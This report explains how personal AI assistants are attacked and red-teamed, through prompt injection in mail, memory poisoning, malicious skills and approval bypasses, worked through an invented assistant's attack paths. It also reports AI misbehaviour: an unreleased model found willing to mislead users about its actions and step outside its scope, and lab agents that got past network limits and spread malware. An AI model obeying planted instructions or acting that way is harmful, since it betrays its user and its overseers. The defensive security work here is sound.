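# Attack surfaces and red-team methods for tool-using personal AI assistants

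## How a personal AI assistant works and why it can be turned against its user

A personal AI assistant is a language model connected to tools, memory and one person's accounts that acts on that person's behalf. Makers mostly sell these products as "agents". The model alone takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, while an assistant can also find the landlord's last message, send the reply and put the inspection in the calendar. To do such tasks, it needs standing access to mail, files and often a means of payment.

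The access that makes an assistant useful also makes its failures more harmful. In guidance for individuals and businesses, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that an assistant that is tricked or makes a mistake may expose private information or take actions the user never intended.

### What people use in late 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that people run on their own computer or in the cloud. The owner picks a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider, and talks to the assistant through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar channel. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) dates OpenClaw's public release to November 2025 and counts more than 330,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (Oman Observer, 2026) describes it as popular with developers and programmers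 at a time when agents had not yet caught on widely.

Meta launched Muse, an assistant for the general public, on 8 September 2026. It was open to people aged 18 and over, at first only in the United States, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches personal AI agent 'Muse' to help with everyday tasks* (2026). Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and Muse checks with them before sending an email or buying something. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and Meta claims that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval.

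OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Dots are available in "eligible markets" to Pro subscribers, whose plans start at $100 a month, and to Business Premium users, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and runs on its own cloud computer. When a dot has no assigned task, it does background research in the user's connected apps, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that it can only read in this mode. Users can write their own rules for when a dot must ask permission. Changing a password or permanently deleting data always requires explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

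CBS News lists Google's Gemini Spark among the competitors, and The Indian Express adds Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. Anthropic used a browser extension for the same job. In August 2025 it began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, which lets its model Claude read and click through web pages, including webmail, in the user's own logged-in browser.

### From a request to an action

When a user types "summarise my unread mail and answer what is urgent", the request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. The harness combines the maker's standing instructions, notes from memory, the user's request and a list of tools into one long text. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to search a mailbox or send a message.

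Skills add to the same text. A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that gives the assistant a new ability. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw skill as having three layers: metadata that helps the assistant decide when to use it, instructions in plain language, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a related product for offices, shows that the text can also include attached files, content from connected apps, the contents of a Slack channel, and documents that the agent itself produced earlier.

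The model takes this text and returns a tool call, a short structured request for unread messages that names the mail-search tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so no search happens until the harness runs the call.

Before acting, the harness checks permissions. A permission is a rule, enforced by the harness or the connected service, on what the assistant may read or do. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's own settings control how it uses a connected app once it has access, but do not change the access the other service has granted. A mail provider may therefore allow the assistant to send mail while a setting in the harness forbids it, in which case only that setting prevents the model from sending mail.

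The harness usually runs a mail search without asking the user first. Suppose the search returns twelve messages. The harness adds their full text to the existing context and sends everything to the model again. The model then writes its summary and proposes a reply to one message, about a boiler inspection tomorrow morning.

Sending that answer is a consequential action, meaning one that is hard or impossible to undo, or that sends private data to someone else. A well-designed harness pauses before such an action takes effect and asks for approval, which is the user's agreement to that specific action. OpenAI's workspace agents require human approval by default for any action that changes something, though the agent's builder can change this default. The Isle of Man centre recommends that people approve external emails, deletions, permission changes, code execution, and any financial or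 irreversible action.

If the user agrees, the tool sends the message, the harness adds the confirmation to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. To avoid interrupting people at every turn, makers may let a rule or a model approve an action in the user's place. This is called automatic approval, and Meta's Sentinel does some of this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

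The harness may also save information for later sessions, such as a note that messages from the landlord are urgent. Wang and colleagues distinguish working memory, which holds intermediate results, from a short-term record of recent conversations and a long-term store of preferences and knowledge. Anything in the long-term store can reappear in the assembled text weeks later, which makes memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or instructions in that store, useful to attackers.

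### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

By the second pass, the assembled text includes words from the maker, the user, whoever wrote the installed skills, and twelve correspondents, any of whom may be a stranger. The harness labels the parts, and makers train their models to give the user's words more weight than words in a message. But the model receives the labels and the messages as one sequence of text, and its preference for the user's words is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces.

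A conventional mail program, by contrast, can display a message that asks for a file without sending the file, because no part of the program treats the message body as instructions. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) makes this comparison and then demonstrates the consequence in a test described below.

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which an assistant reads content, such as an email, and follows instructions planted in it as if the user had given them. They pointed out that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker needs no access to the application and can simply place text where it will later retrieve it. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a filter for such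 attacks, also attributes the weakness to the joining of untrusted data into the model's input. It distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to override the model's own safety features.

Even with better labels, the example request "Answer what is urgent" would pose a difficulty, because it tells the assistant to look for requests in the mail and act on some of them. The message about the boiler contains a request that the user wants dealt with. A rule to ignore everything in a message that reads like an instruction would keep the user safe but make the product useless. The assistant therefore has to judge which requests its user would endorse, and an attacker can write a request that appears to be one of them. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

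Robert Triggs of Android Authority tried something close to this in February 2026. He installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, gave it a throwaway Gmail account and some fake documents, and scheduled it to summarise unread mail every five minutes. The assistant used a small version of Qwen3 running on his PC. He emailed it from an address new to the assistant, asking for bank details. The assistant searched the documents folder, chose a fake bank statement and mailed it back to him, without being told which file to pick or how to send a reply. He got it to delete the folder and run a script from the internet in the same way.

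Both the model and the setup around it failed. The assistant only needed to summarise mail, yet it had permission to send messages and open documents, and it could send mail without approval. Withholding those permissions or requiring approval to send would have contained the leak, even with the same vulnerable model. A tester would notice the failure in the log, which showed a file search and an outgoing message that the task did not require.

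Triggs then tried other inexpensive models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini complied as readily as Qwen3. GPT-5 nano read the financial files but asked for confirmation before going further. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation, though they searched for the bank documents until he hit a usage limit. One person's trial of a handful of small models, all well behind the one that runs Dots, cannot show how often a current product would fail. The better results also call for caution, because GPT-5 nano stopped only when the model happened to ask for confirmation. The harness had let Qwen3's message through and would presumably have let GPT-5 nano's through as well.

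Newer products have had similar problems. A researcher built a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool, and Muse then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Meta responded by training its detection on the technique, as discussed below. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", and the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the statement's candour. Nothing in Muse's later record suggests that anyone has solved the problem.

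### Three sources of harm

When an assistant sends a private document to a stranger, the outgoing message looks the same whatever the cause. An outside attacker may have planted instructions in something the assistant read, or supplied a malicious skill, in which case the user is the victim. The user may have bad intentions and want help with a fraud that the maker's rules forbid. Or the assistant may have gone beyond its instructions without anyone prompting it to, because it misread something or pursued its task too far.

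Developers test for direct misuse, prompt injection and loss of control separately. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the model family behind Muse, covers the first two in its red-team chapter and loss of control in another. The three problems also need different defenses. A filter on incoming mail may catch prompt injections, but it won't stop a user who means harm or an assistant that overreaches when the mail is harmless.

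Overreach has become a concern for the companies that build assistants. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News quotes an OpenAI safety executive as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization." Business Standard adds that OpenAI found the model highly willing to mislead users about its actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played this down, saying the model was a little worse on a few evaluations. These findings concern the unreleased model and don't show how often Dots, which run on its predecessor, overreach.

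The approval step applies to the proposed action, whatever led the model to propose it, so in principle one control covers both a hijacked assistant and one that overreaches unprompted. It fails in both cases if a consequential action that needs approval can take effect without valid approval, which is called an approval bypass. A model that misdescribes its actions is a particular worry if the user relies on its description when deciding whether to approve them. The rest of this report focuses on outside attackers and discusses unprompted overreach where approval is at issue. It mostly leaves out malicious users, because the accounts a personal assistant can reach are the user's own.

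### What a red team does that a benchmark does not

A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. To test a personal assistant, the team uses test accounts and planted messages to try to make it do something its maker has promised it will not do.

A benchmark is a fixed list of test cases with a scoring rule. Everyone runs the same cases, so results can be compared between models and between versions of one product, and developers can rerun the benchmark after every change. However, developers can also tune a defence to those cases, which cover only what their writers thought of. A red team adapts its approach to the product's responses, and may attack the software around the model instead of the model itself.

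Muse's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, shows how much that freedom can matter. eWEEK reports 64 valid findings among more than 630 submissions, and about $1.2 million in payments. The largest award, $300,000, was for a flaw in a login check rather than in the model, and a benchmark of hostile emails would not have found it. The check trusted a marker that a local component added to incoming requests. After a system migration, requests from outside carried the same marker. About four months before launch, this let a researcher read conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff used for testing. Meta shut the service down and removed the assumption behind the check.

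The web page that imitated Muse's browsing tool was found through open-ended testing and then became a fixed test. Meta reports that its detectors now catch the original technique and 100 variations of it. These cases are useful to rerun after every update, but they provide little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who has seen them and tries something else. eWEEK notes that Meta's disclosure includes neither independent validation nor a false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much legitimate content the detectors also block.

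Willison writes that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining gap and use it. OpenAI has partly automated the search for such gaps with GPT-Red, a red-teaming system that uses self-play (training in which a system improves by competing against itself) to make models more robust to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* also describes continuous testing by internal and external experts.

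## Mapping the attack surfaces of one assistant

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence a system or get something out of it. A map of a personal assistant's attack surface has to show where outside text comes in, which tools the assistant can use, and how the two are connected. The harm comes from those connections, such as when an email can influence a payment. A hostile email does little damage if the assistant can only read, and a payment tool is fairly safe if only the user can influence what it pays.

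The security firm Trail of Bits mapped the attack surface of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), divides the product into two trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and follows the data paths that the assistant's tools open between them. The tools can fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history. The map showed that an attacker might use these reasonable features to take private data out of accounts the user was logged in to.

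### The worked example

From here on, the example is an invented assistant called Porter. It runs on its maker's cloud machine and works for one person through a chat window. It can read the user's whole mailbox, including attachments, and the calendar, where invitations from anyone appear automatically. It can send mail as the user and pay bills from one bank account. It saves notes about the user's preferences and affairs, and loads the relevant ones into later sessions. It can install skills from a public catalogue, and their code runs on the same machine, with internet access.

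Porter must get approval before every payment and before it writes to a new recipient, defined as an address the user's account has never sent mail to. The approval screen shows the address and full text of a message, or the payee's name and the amount of a payment. Porter needs no approval to write to a known address, save a note or install a skill. Some of these design choices are deliberately weak so that there are flaws to find.

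### Six lists

*From Models to Services* (2026) sorts the assets a hosted AI service should protect into six classes: the model, the application around it, user data, training data, the model's intended behaviour, and resources such as computing time and billing. Porter's maker will care about all six, while its user cares mostly about the data, the behaviour and the bill. The user can also lose money and reputation, because Porter sends messages as the user. The mailbox holds password resets and medical letters, and the calendar shows when the house is empty.

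The next step is to list every channel through which an outsider can place content. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) does this for an assistant that helps security analysts. Its trusted inputs include approved policies and commands from logged-in analysts, while its untrusted or partly trusted inputs include web pages, comments on support tickets and email headers. Headers are easy to overlook because a designer may think of them as technical labels, but the sender can write some of them. Porter's channels include message bodies, subject lines, senders' display names, attachments, the titles and notes of invitations, the contents of skills, and the payment references that billers write. They also include mail from friends, since a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

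The third list covers every tool that can cause harm. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that each tool transfers data between trust zones, often along paths its designers did not intend. It is therefore better to judge a tool by what it moves and where than by how dangerous its name sounds. Porter's harmless-sounding mail search gathers material that another tool might send out. A payment moves money, but it also sends the payee a short reference, which can carry a small amount of data out.

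The fourth surface is everything that persists between sessions. Porter keeps its notes, installed skills, settings and record of known addresses. A later section divides this stored state into capability, identity and knowledge. The mailbox also persists, so a message that Porter ignores today may turn up in a search months later. Wang and colleagues warn that a poisoned note can also outlast the message it came from.

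The fifth list records every credential, with what it permits beside what the job needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. Porter's mail credential lets its holder write to anyone. Only the harness enforces the rule about new recipients, and the credential is stored on the machine where skills run their code. Porter's maker handled the bank credential more carefully, keeping it in a separate payment service that pays only when it has its own record of the user's approval.

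The last list contains every point where something gains trust. Porter has at least four:

- An address becomes known after one message and stays known for good.
- A stranger's claim becomes Porter's own record when Porter saves it as a note.
- A skill's author gains a standing place in the model's text when Porter installs the skill.
- A proposed payment becomes a real one when the user agrees to it.

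Software can place a check at each of these points, though not inside the model itself.

Teams that know how to map ordinary software can use conventional threat modelling for much of this work. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) extends LINDDUN, an established method for finding privacy threats, to generative AI. Three specialists mapped the data flows of an assistant made up of several agents and found 98 privacy threats. Only nine depended on a threat characteristic that the framework had added for generative AI. The specialists were testing their own framework and looked only at privacy, and the count doesn't show which threats are worst.

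Dividing a system into trust zones, a habit from ordinary software, needs care here. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, draws eight trust zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This saves a lot of work if the zones are right. But *ASTELD* (2026) finds in a case study of OpenClaw that the model reads untrusted content in the same security domain as the tool engine, which has full system privileges. Treating that domain as one safe zone would leave out the most important attack path in the product, from the model to the tool engine. The model should have its own zone, so that every tool call crosses a zone boundary.

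### Joining channels to harmful actions

Once the lists are complete, the mapper makes a table of channels against harmful actions and writes in each cell whatever check the software enforces between the two. The model's own judgement does not count as a check.

| Channel, and who can write to it | When it can take effect | Mail private data to a new address | Mail private data to a known address | Make a wrong payment | Save a false note or install a bad skill |
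|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail (anyone) | When Porter reads the message | Approval | None | Approval | None |
| Invitations (anyone) | When Porter reads the calendar | Approval | None | Approval | None |
| Payment references (billers) | When Porter checks a payment | Approval | None | Approval | None |
| Skill instructions (the skill's author) | Whenever Porter uses the skill | Approval | None | Approval | None |
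| Saved notes (anyone whose claim Porter saved) | Any later session | Approval | None | Approval | None |
| Skill code (the skill's author) | Whenever the code runs | None | None | Approval | None |

The five rows of text are identical because Porter's checks apply to its tools, and every kind of text reaches those tools through the same model. A better check on outgoing mail would therefore protect against hostile messages, invitations and notes, whereas a filter on incoming mail would leave the other rows unchanged.

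Skill code, by contrast, can take the mail credential and contact the mail provider directly. This would be an approval bypass, because the harness could not apply its rule about new recipients.

The paths then need ranking, since no team can test them all equally. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* first builds attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. Porter's paths can be ranked well enough at this stage by how bad the result would be, whether anyone could undo it, who could start the attack, and how many separate checks would have to fail. Multiplying guessed probabilities would make the ranking look more precise than it is.

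I would rank the theft of the mailbox through skill code first because it takes only one installation, no check prevents it, and nobody can recall the data. The leak to a known address is second, since anyone who gets one reply from the user can attempt it. A wrong payment ranks a little lower, despite the loss of money, because it needs the user's agreement. Tests may well change this order.

### Two paths through the map

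Suppose the user is selling a bicycle and a stranger writes to ask about it. Porter drafts a reply and asks for approval because the address is new. The user approves, and the address now counts as known. A few days later, the same person sends a second message containing planted instructions. Porter follows them, searching the mailbox and forwarding private messages to the stranger without asking for approval, because the address is known.

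*Rethinking Penetration Testing* would class this as a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority to serve an attacker's aim. The rule failed because one harmless reply is enough to let Porter send anything to an address without approval. A tester would see canary data (fake secrets planted in the test account) in an outgoing message that has no approval in the log. The fix is to make approval depend on a message's content as well as its destination. A team that counted only approval bypasses would miss this failure, because Porter's rules never required approval for the action.

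The other path uses Porter's memory. A stranger writes that the water company has changed banks, and Porter saves the new account number as a useful fact. Three weeks later the real water bill arrives. Porter takes the amount from the bill and the account number from its notes, then asks the user to approve the payment. The screen shows the water company's name and the correct amount, so the user approves and the money goes to the stranger.

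Porter accepted a payment detail from an unverified message, and the approval screen left out the account number. A tester could catch the first failure within minutes by inspecting Porter's notes after it reads the message. To catch the second, the tester would need to run a later session with a genuine bill and check whether the proposed account number differs from the one used last time. Porter's maker could fix both failures by storing payees' account details where only the user can change them, and by having the approval screen show the account number and flag any change.

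### Screening the design with two rules

A full map takes time. Two short rules can tell a designer much sooner whether a combination of features is dangerous.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three abilities in one assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an assistant with all three into handing over private data. He published the rule in June 2025 for people who connect tools from different makers, because no single maker can then see the whole combination. He also warned that there are almost limitless ways for data to get out. For example, loading a web image can send data to whoever runs the server, as can a link that the user clicks.

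Porter has all three abilities, and the rule correctly flags the bicycle path. According to Willison, makers fixed most of the published attacks of this kind by blocking the route through which data could leave. Porter's approval rule is meant to do the same, but it only blocks new addresses. Data can still leave through known addresses and through the internet access that skill code has.

The trifecta leaves out attacks like the one on the water bill, where the stranger receives money and no private data. Removing every way to send data out would not have prevented it. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that his rule covers only the theft of data. The rule also doesn't account for delayed attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposes persistent memory as a fourth ability, because an attack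 can be stored in memory and take effect later. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has a reason to find new dangers, but Porter's second path works just as the company describes.

The combination can be dangerous even without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues that an agent with all three abilities can cause harm while following its task, for instance by carrying a sensitive value from one tool to another.

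Meta's rule, published in October 2025, has an older model in browser security. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a guideline from 2019 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Its programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

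- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes writing, deleting and paying, so this rule applies to the water bill case, which the trifecta misses. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent must not act autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

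Porter has all three, so its security depends on whether its approvals are good enough. Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot, which may send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Porter's rule is similar, but it treats known contacts as trusted, and a stranger can become known by asking about a bicycle.

Memory causes more trouble because the rule applies within a session. Suppose Porter's maker splits the work between two sessions. One reads strangers' mail and can save notes, but cannot see the rest of the mailbox, send mail or make payments. The other pays bills and reads mail only from established billers. Each session seems to have at most two of the properties, but the false account number still passes from the first to the second in a note.

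Whether this design satisfies the rule depends on whether the memory store counts as a sensitive system. Willison had objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only systems that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also changed the label on its diagram's two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, a memory that later influences payments is surely a sensitive system, so the first session breaks the rule. That result is sensible, but a mapper can reach it only by already knowing how the notes will be used. The rule works best as a quick check on a map that follows data across sessions.

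Meta itself also notes that the rule does not protect against the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Willison nevertheless called it the best practical advice available for building agents while there is no dependable defence against prompt injection. For Porter, both rules lead to the right first conclusion, that the design needs more scrutiny before anyone uses it.

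### What OpenClaw's users and developers report

Reports from people who run a real assistant can reveal attack surfaces that a map drawn up at a desk leaves out. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) gathers such reports about OpenClaw from Reddit discussions and security-labelled issues in OpenClaw's official GitHub repository.

The researchers began with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026. Two language models screened the posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of the 1,218 that both models flagged. The researchers also collected 358 GitHub issues and kept 180 that described a concrete concern. Two people reviewed each item independently, and a third settled disagreements.

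The researchers then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws maintained by the research organisation MITRE. One report could receive several labels if it gave evidence of several flaws. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, which they grouped into eight categories. The last column below places each category on Porter's map.

| Category | Instances | Share | What the reports describe | Place on Porter's map |
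|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Exposed interfaces, weak logins, overly broad permissions | The mail credential |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files leaking through outputs and logs | Mail to known addresses |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside content that steers the model or a tool | Mail, invitations, payment references |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills, plugins and dependencies | Skill code |
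| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys | The credential stored beside skill code |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Publicly reachable services, unsafe connections | Missing |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Endless retries, runaway costs | Missing |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals | Missing |

Access, exposure and injection account for 70.4% of the instances. The small categories are more useful for Porter because its table has no place for them. One OpenClaw user reported that the assistant got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in six hours. Porter's list of assets includes the bill, but no column covers an action that only wastes money, so the map needs one. The map also needs an entry for the log, because detecting either of the paths traced above depends on it.

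The percentages are a poor guide to how likely each kind of attack is. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and some of the posts they quote are warnings rather than reports of incidents, such as one saying that a malicious email "could" steal data. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw assistants ran without trouble over the same months, so the counts cannot be converted into a rate.

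Reddit also influences the counts more than GitHub does. Its posts received about two labels each and the GitHub issues barely more than one, so Reddit supplies 63% of the instances from fewer than half of the reports. The forums may also hold many more relevant posts than the study found. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no misses. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 360 of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, more than twice the number they kept. They describe their counts as lower bounds.

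A larger sample would still have the main bias, because people report what they notice. An interface left open to the internet is easy to find and complain about, and it is a typical problem for people who run OpenClaw themselves. Porter's maker runs the servers, so its users would have fewer such complaints. The victim in the bicycle path example might never look in the sent folder. The victim of the false account number would learn of it when the water company sent a reminder, and might blame the bank. A category with few reports may therefore be rare, or its attacks may succeed unnoticed.

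## Planning and running the red-team exercise

The map of Porter is a ranked list of suspected weaknesses, which a red-team exercise tests on the working product. The team decides what question to answer and what the simulated attacker knows and can reach, then gets permission and builds test accounts. Then it attacks, keeps the evidence, sorts and reports the findings, and tests the fixes.

Government guidance on this work was still in development in 2026. In January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. CAISI had already concluded from its own experiments that shared test frameworks need continual improvement and that tests must adapt as defences improve.

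OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, has a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications. It links prompt injection to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A red team can use the list to check the scope of its exercise, since a team that only plants hostile text could miss the other four.

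The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be properly mitigated. The centre thinks defenders can at best make it less likely or less harmful, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

### The question and the attacker

A useful question for the exercise is whether a stranger who can only send email can use the assistant to get private messages out of the mailbox or money out of the bank account. Asking whether anyone can get the assistant to obey a planted instruction is less useful, because the answer is almost certainly yes. One documented success is enough to show that the stranger's attack is possible, while failures show only that the testers did not manage it in the time they had.

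*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns such questions into repeatable tests by fixing six elements in advance. The table lists these elements for the bicycle path, in which a stranger becomes a known contact and then has private mail forwarded.

| Element | Porter's bicycle path |
|---|---|
| Application: the agent and all it works with | Porter with a test mailbox, calendar and payment service |
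| Initial state | Several months of invented mail with canary data, and a request to deal with replies to the advertisement |
| Security policy | Private mail goes only to people the user has chosen to send it to |
| Attack objective | Get one piece of canary data into a message to the stranger |
| Attacker constraints | Twenty messages from one new address; the attacker sees Porter's replies and nothing else |
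| Oracle: the program that decides whether the attack worked | A search of the test mail server's outgoing messages for canary data |

The policy is based on what the user needs, because Porter's existing rules allow the leak. Someone also has to play the user and answer Porter's approval requests. That person should follow a script written beforehand, because a tester who knows which message is hostile will refuse things a real user would accept.

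How to interpret a successful attack depends on what the attacker knew. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB) to test OpenClaw. PASB assumes an outside attacker who knows the documented tools but cannot see the model's internals, its standing instructions or the user's private data. The attacker can, however, watch the assistant's tool calls, which a stranger writing to Porter could not do. One public competition described below went further and told attackers exactly which tool call they had to cause, so its organisers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

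Giving testers inside knowledge saves them days of reconnaissance that a patient attacker could do anyway. Porter's testers get the tool list and the logs, then repeat every successful attack using only what an outsider would have. The report includes attacks that work only with inside knowledge but ranks them lower.

A team that borrows a threat model should also check what it excludes. PASB leaves out data theft that bypasses the agent's tools, which makes sense for a study of the agent's decisions. But for Porter, the same exclusion would leave out the top-ranked path on the map, the theft of the mailbox through skill code.

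### Choosing the conditions

| Option | What speaks for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Cheap to repeat; good for comparing models | Permissions, approvals, credentials, skill code |
| Whole product | Tests what people will use | Which part caused a failure, unless the logs are good |
| Simulated services | Safe, and the team can reset them | Quirks of the real mail provider or bank |
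| Live services | Includes those quirks | Rare cases, because resets are hard and mistakes reach other people |
| Safeguards on | Shows what users would face | Weaknesses that one safeguard happens to hide |
| Safeguards off | Shows what happens if a safeguard fails | The protection users actually have |
| Internal team | Knows the design and can start at once | Flaws in assumptions it shares with the designers |
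| Outside specialists | Bring experience of other products | Details they have no time to learn |
| Public competition | Many people with different ideas | Whatever the rules and prizes do not reward |
| Automated attacker | Tireless, and easy to rerun after each update | Techniques and routes outside its design |

There is a strong case for testing the whole product before deciding whether to release it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the company's own red team, covering products from coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents the team could exploit usually had the same failings, none of which a test of the model alone would find: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on network connections, and secrets stored in plain text.

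Simulated services are the better default, provided the product's own code stays intact. Zhou and colleagues built GreyZone from ten independently developed agent applications and replaced outside services only where they needed control. The email assistant, for instance, runs its normal workflow against an imitation of Gmail. Porter's team can do the same. If the provider allows it, the team can then use its own live accounts to check the few findings that depend on the provider's behaviour.

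The first attacks on Porter should run with every safeguard on, because users will have them on. When an attack fails, the team repeats it with one safeguard off to learn what stopped it. If the model obeyed the attack and only a filter caught the outgoing message, Porter would leak data if the filter missed a similar message.

### Permission and containment

Porter's maker can authorise attacks on Porter but not on the mail provider, the bank or the public skill catalogue, so the test needs either their permission or stand-ins for them. The written authorisation names the systems, dates, permitted methods and people who may stop the test. Neither human nor automated attackers may go beyond what it permits.

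Written limits did not stop some agents under evaluation at laboratories in 2026. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises two such cases from an OWASP roundup. In July, agents at OpenAI got past network restrictions and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an Anthropic model published a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

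Porter's exercise is milder because nobody asks Porter to break into anything. But the testers will still try to make an assistant that has a mail credential and can run code act against its user. A test message sent to a mistyped address could also deliver a working attack to a stranger's assistant.

According to SC Media, the OWASP roundup stresses that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably contain an agent. It recommends network isolation, narrow credentials, control over publishing, and monitoring. For Porter, these become the following precautions:

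- The test machine can connect only to listed addresses. Requests to anywhere else go to a recorder that answers like a website, so the team can see what Porter tried to send.
- The test mail server cannot deliver to the outside world, and a stand-in for the bank receives the payments.
- Credentials work only in the test environment and expire on the last day.
- Skills come from a private copy of the catalogue, and nothing in the test can publish to the public one.
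- Someone who is not attacking watches the logs and can switch the machine off.
- The team knows whom to call at each outside company if something escapes.

The recorder matters because, if the network silently drops Porter's request, the team may wrongly conclude that Porter never tried to leak anything.

### Test accounts and what PASB found

An empty mailbox is a poor test account because it has nothing to leak and the one hostile message stands out. PASB gives the assistant something to protect. Its three scenarios cover an assistant that reads web pages and community posts, one that has built up a long-term memory of its user, and one that relies on skills whose output an attacker can manipulate. The researchers hosted the web pages themselves and drew 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including 22 for messaging and 18 for payments and other financial transactions.

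Canary strings stand in for private data. The test software runs each interaction from start to finish and records the assistant's replies, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. PASB defines three kinds of successful attack: a canary appears in that record, the assistant makes a tool call that the scenario forbids, or harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying input. The interactions are long in order to capture the third kind, since a wrong payment like the one on Porter's water bill comes weeks after the hostile message.

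Wang, Xu and colleagues ran OpenClaw with three models. In the experiment with planted instructions, the strongest attack triggered the intended harmful skill in 66.8% of trials with Llama-3.1-70B, 61.9% with GPT-4o mini and 52.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. The better of two defences, which wraps the prompt in protective text, cut those rates to 22.0%, 20.1% and 17.1%. Without a defence, attackers retrieved a marked item from long-term memory in 54.0% to 62.5% of trials and changed a marked item in 60.4% to 71.5%.

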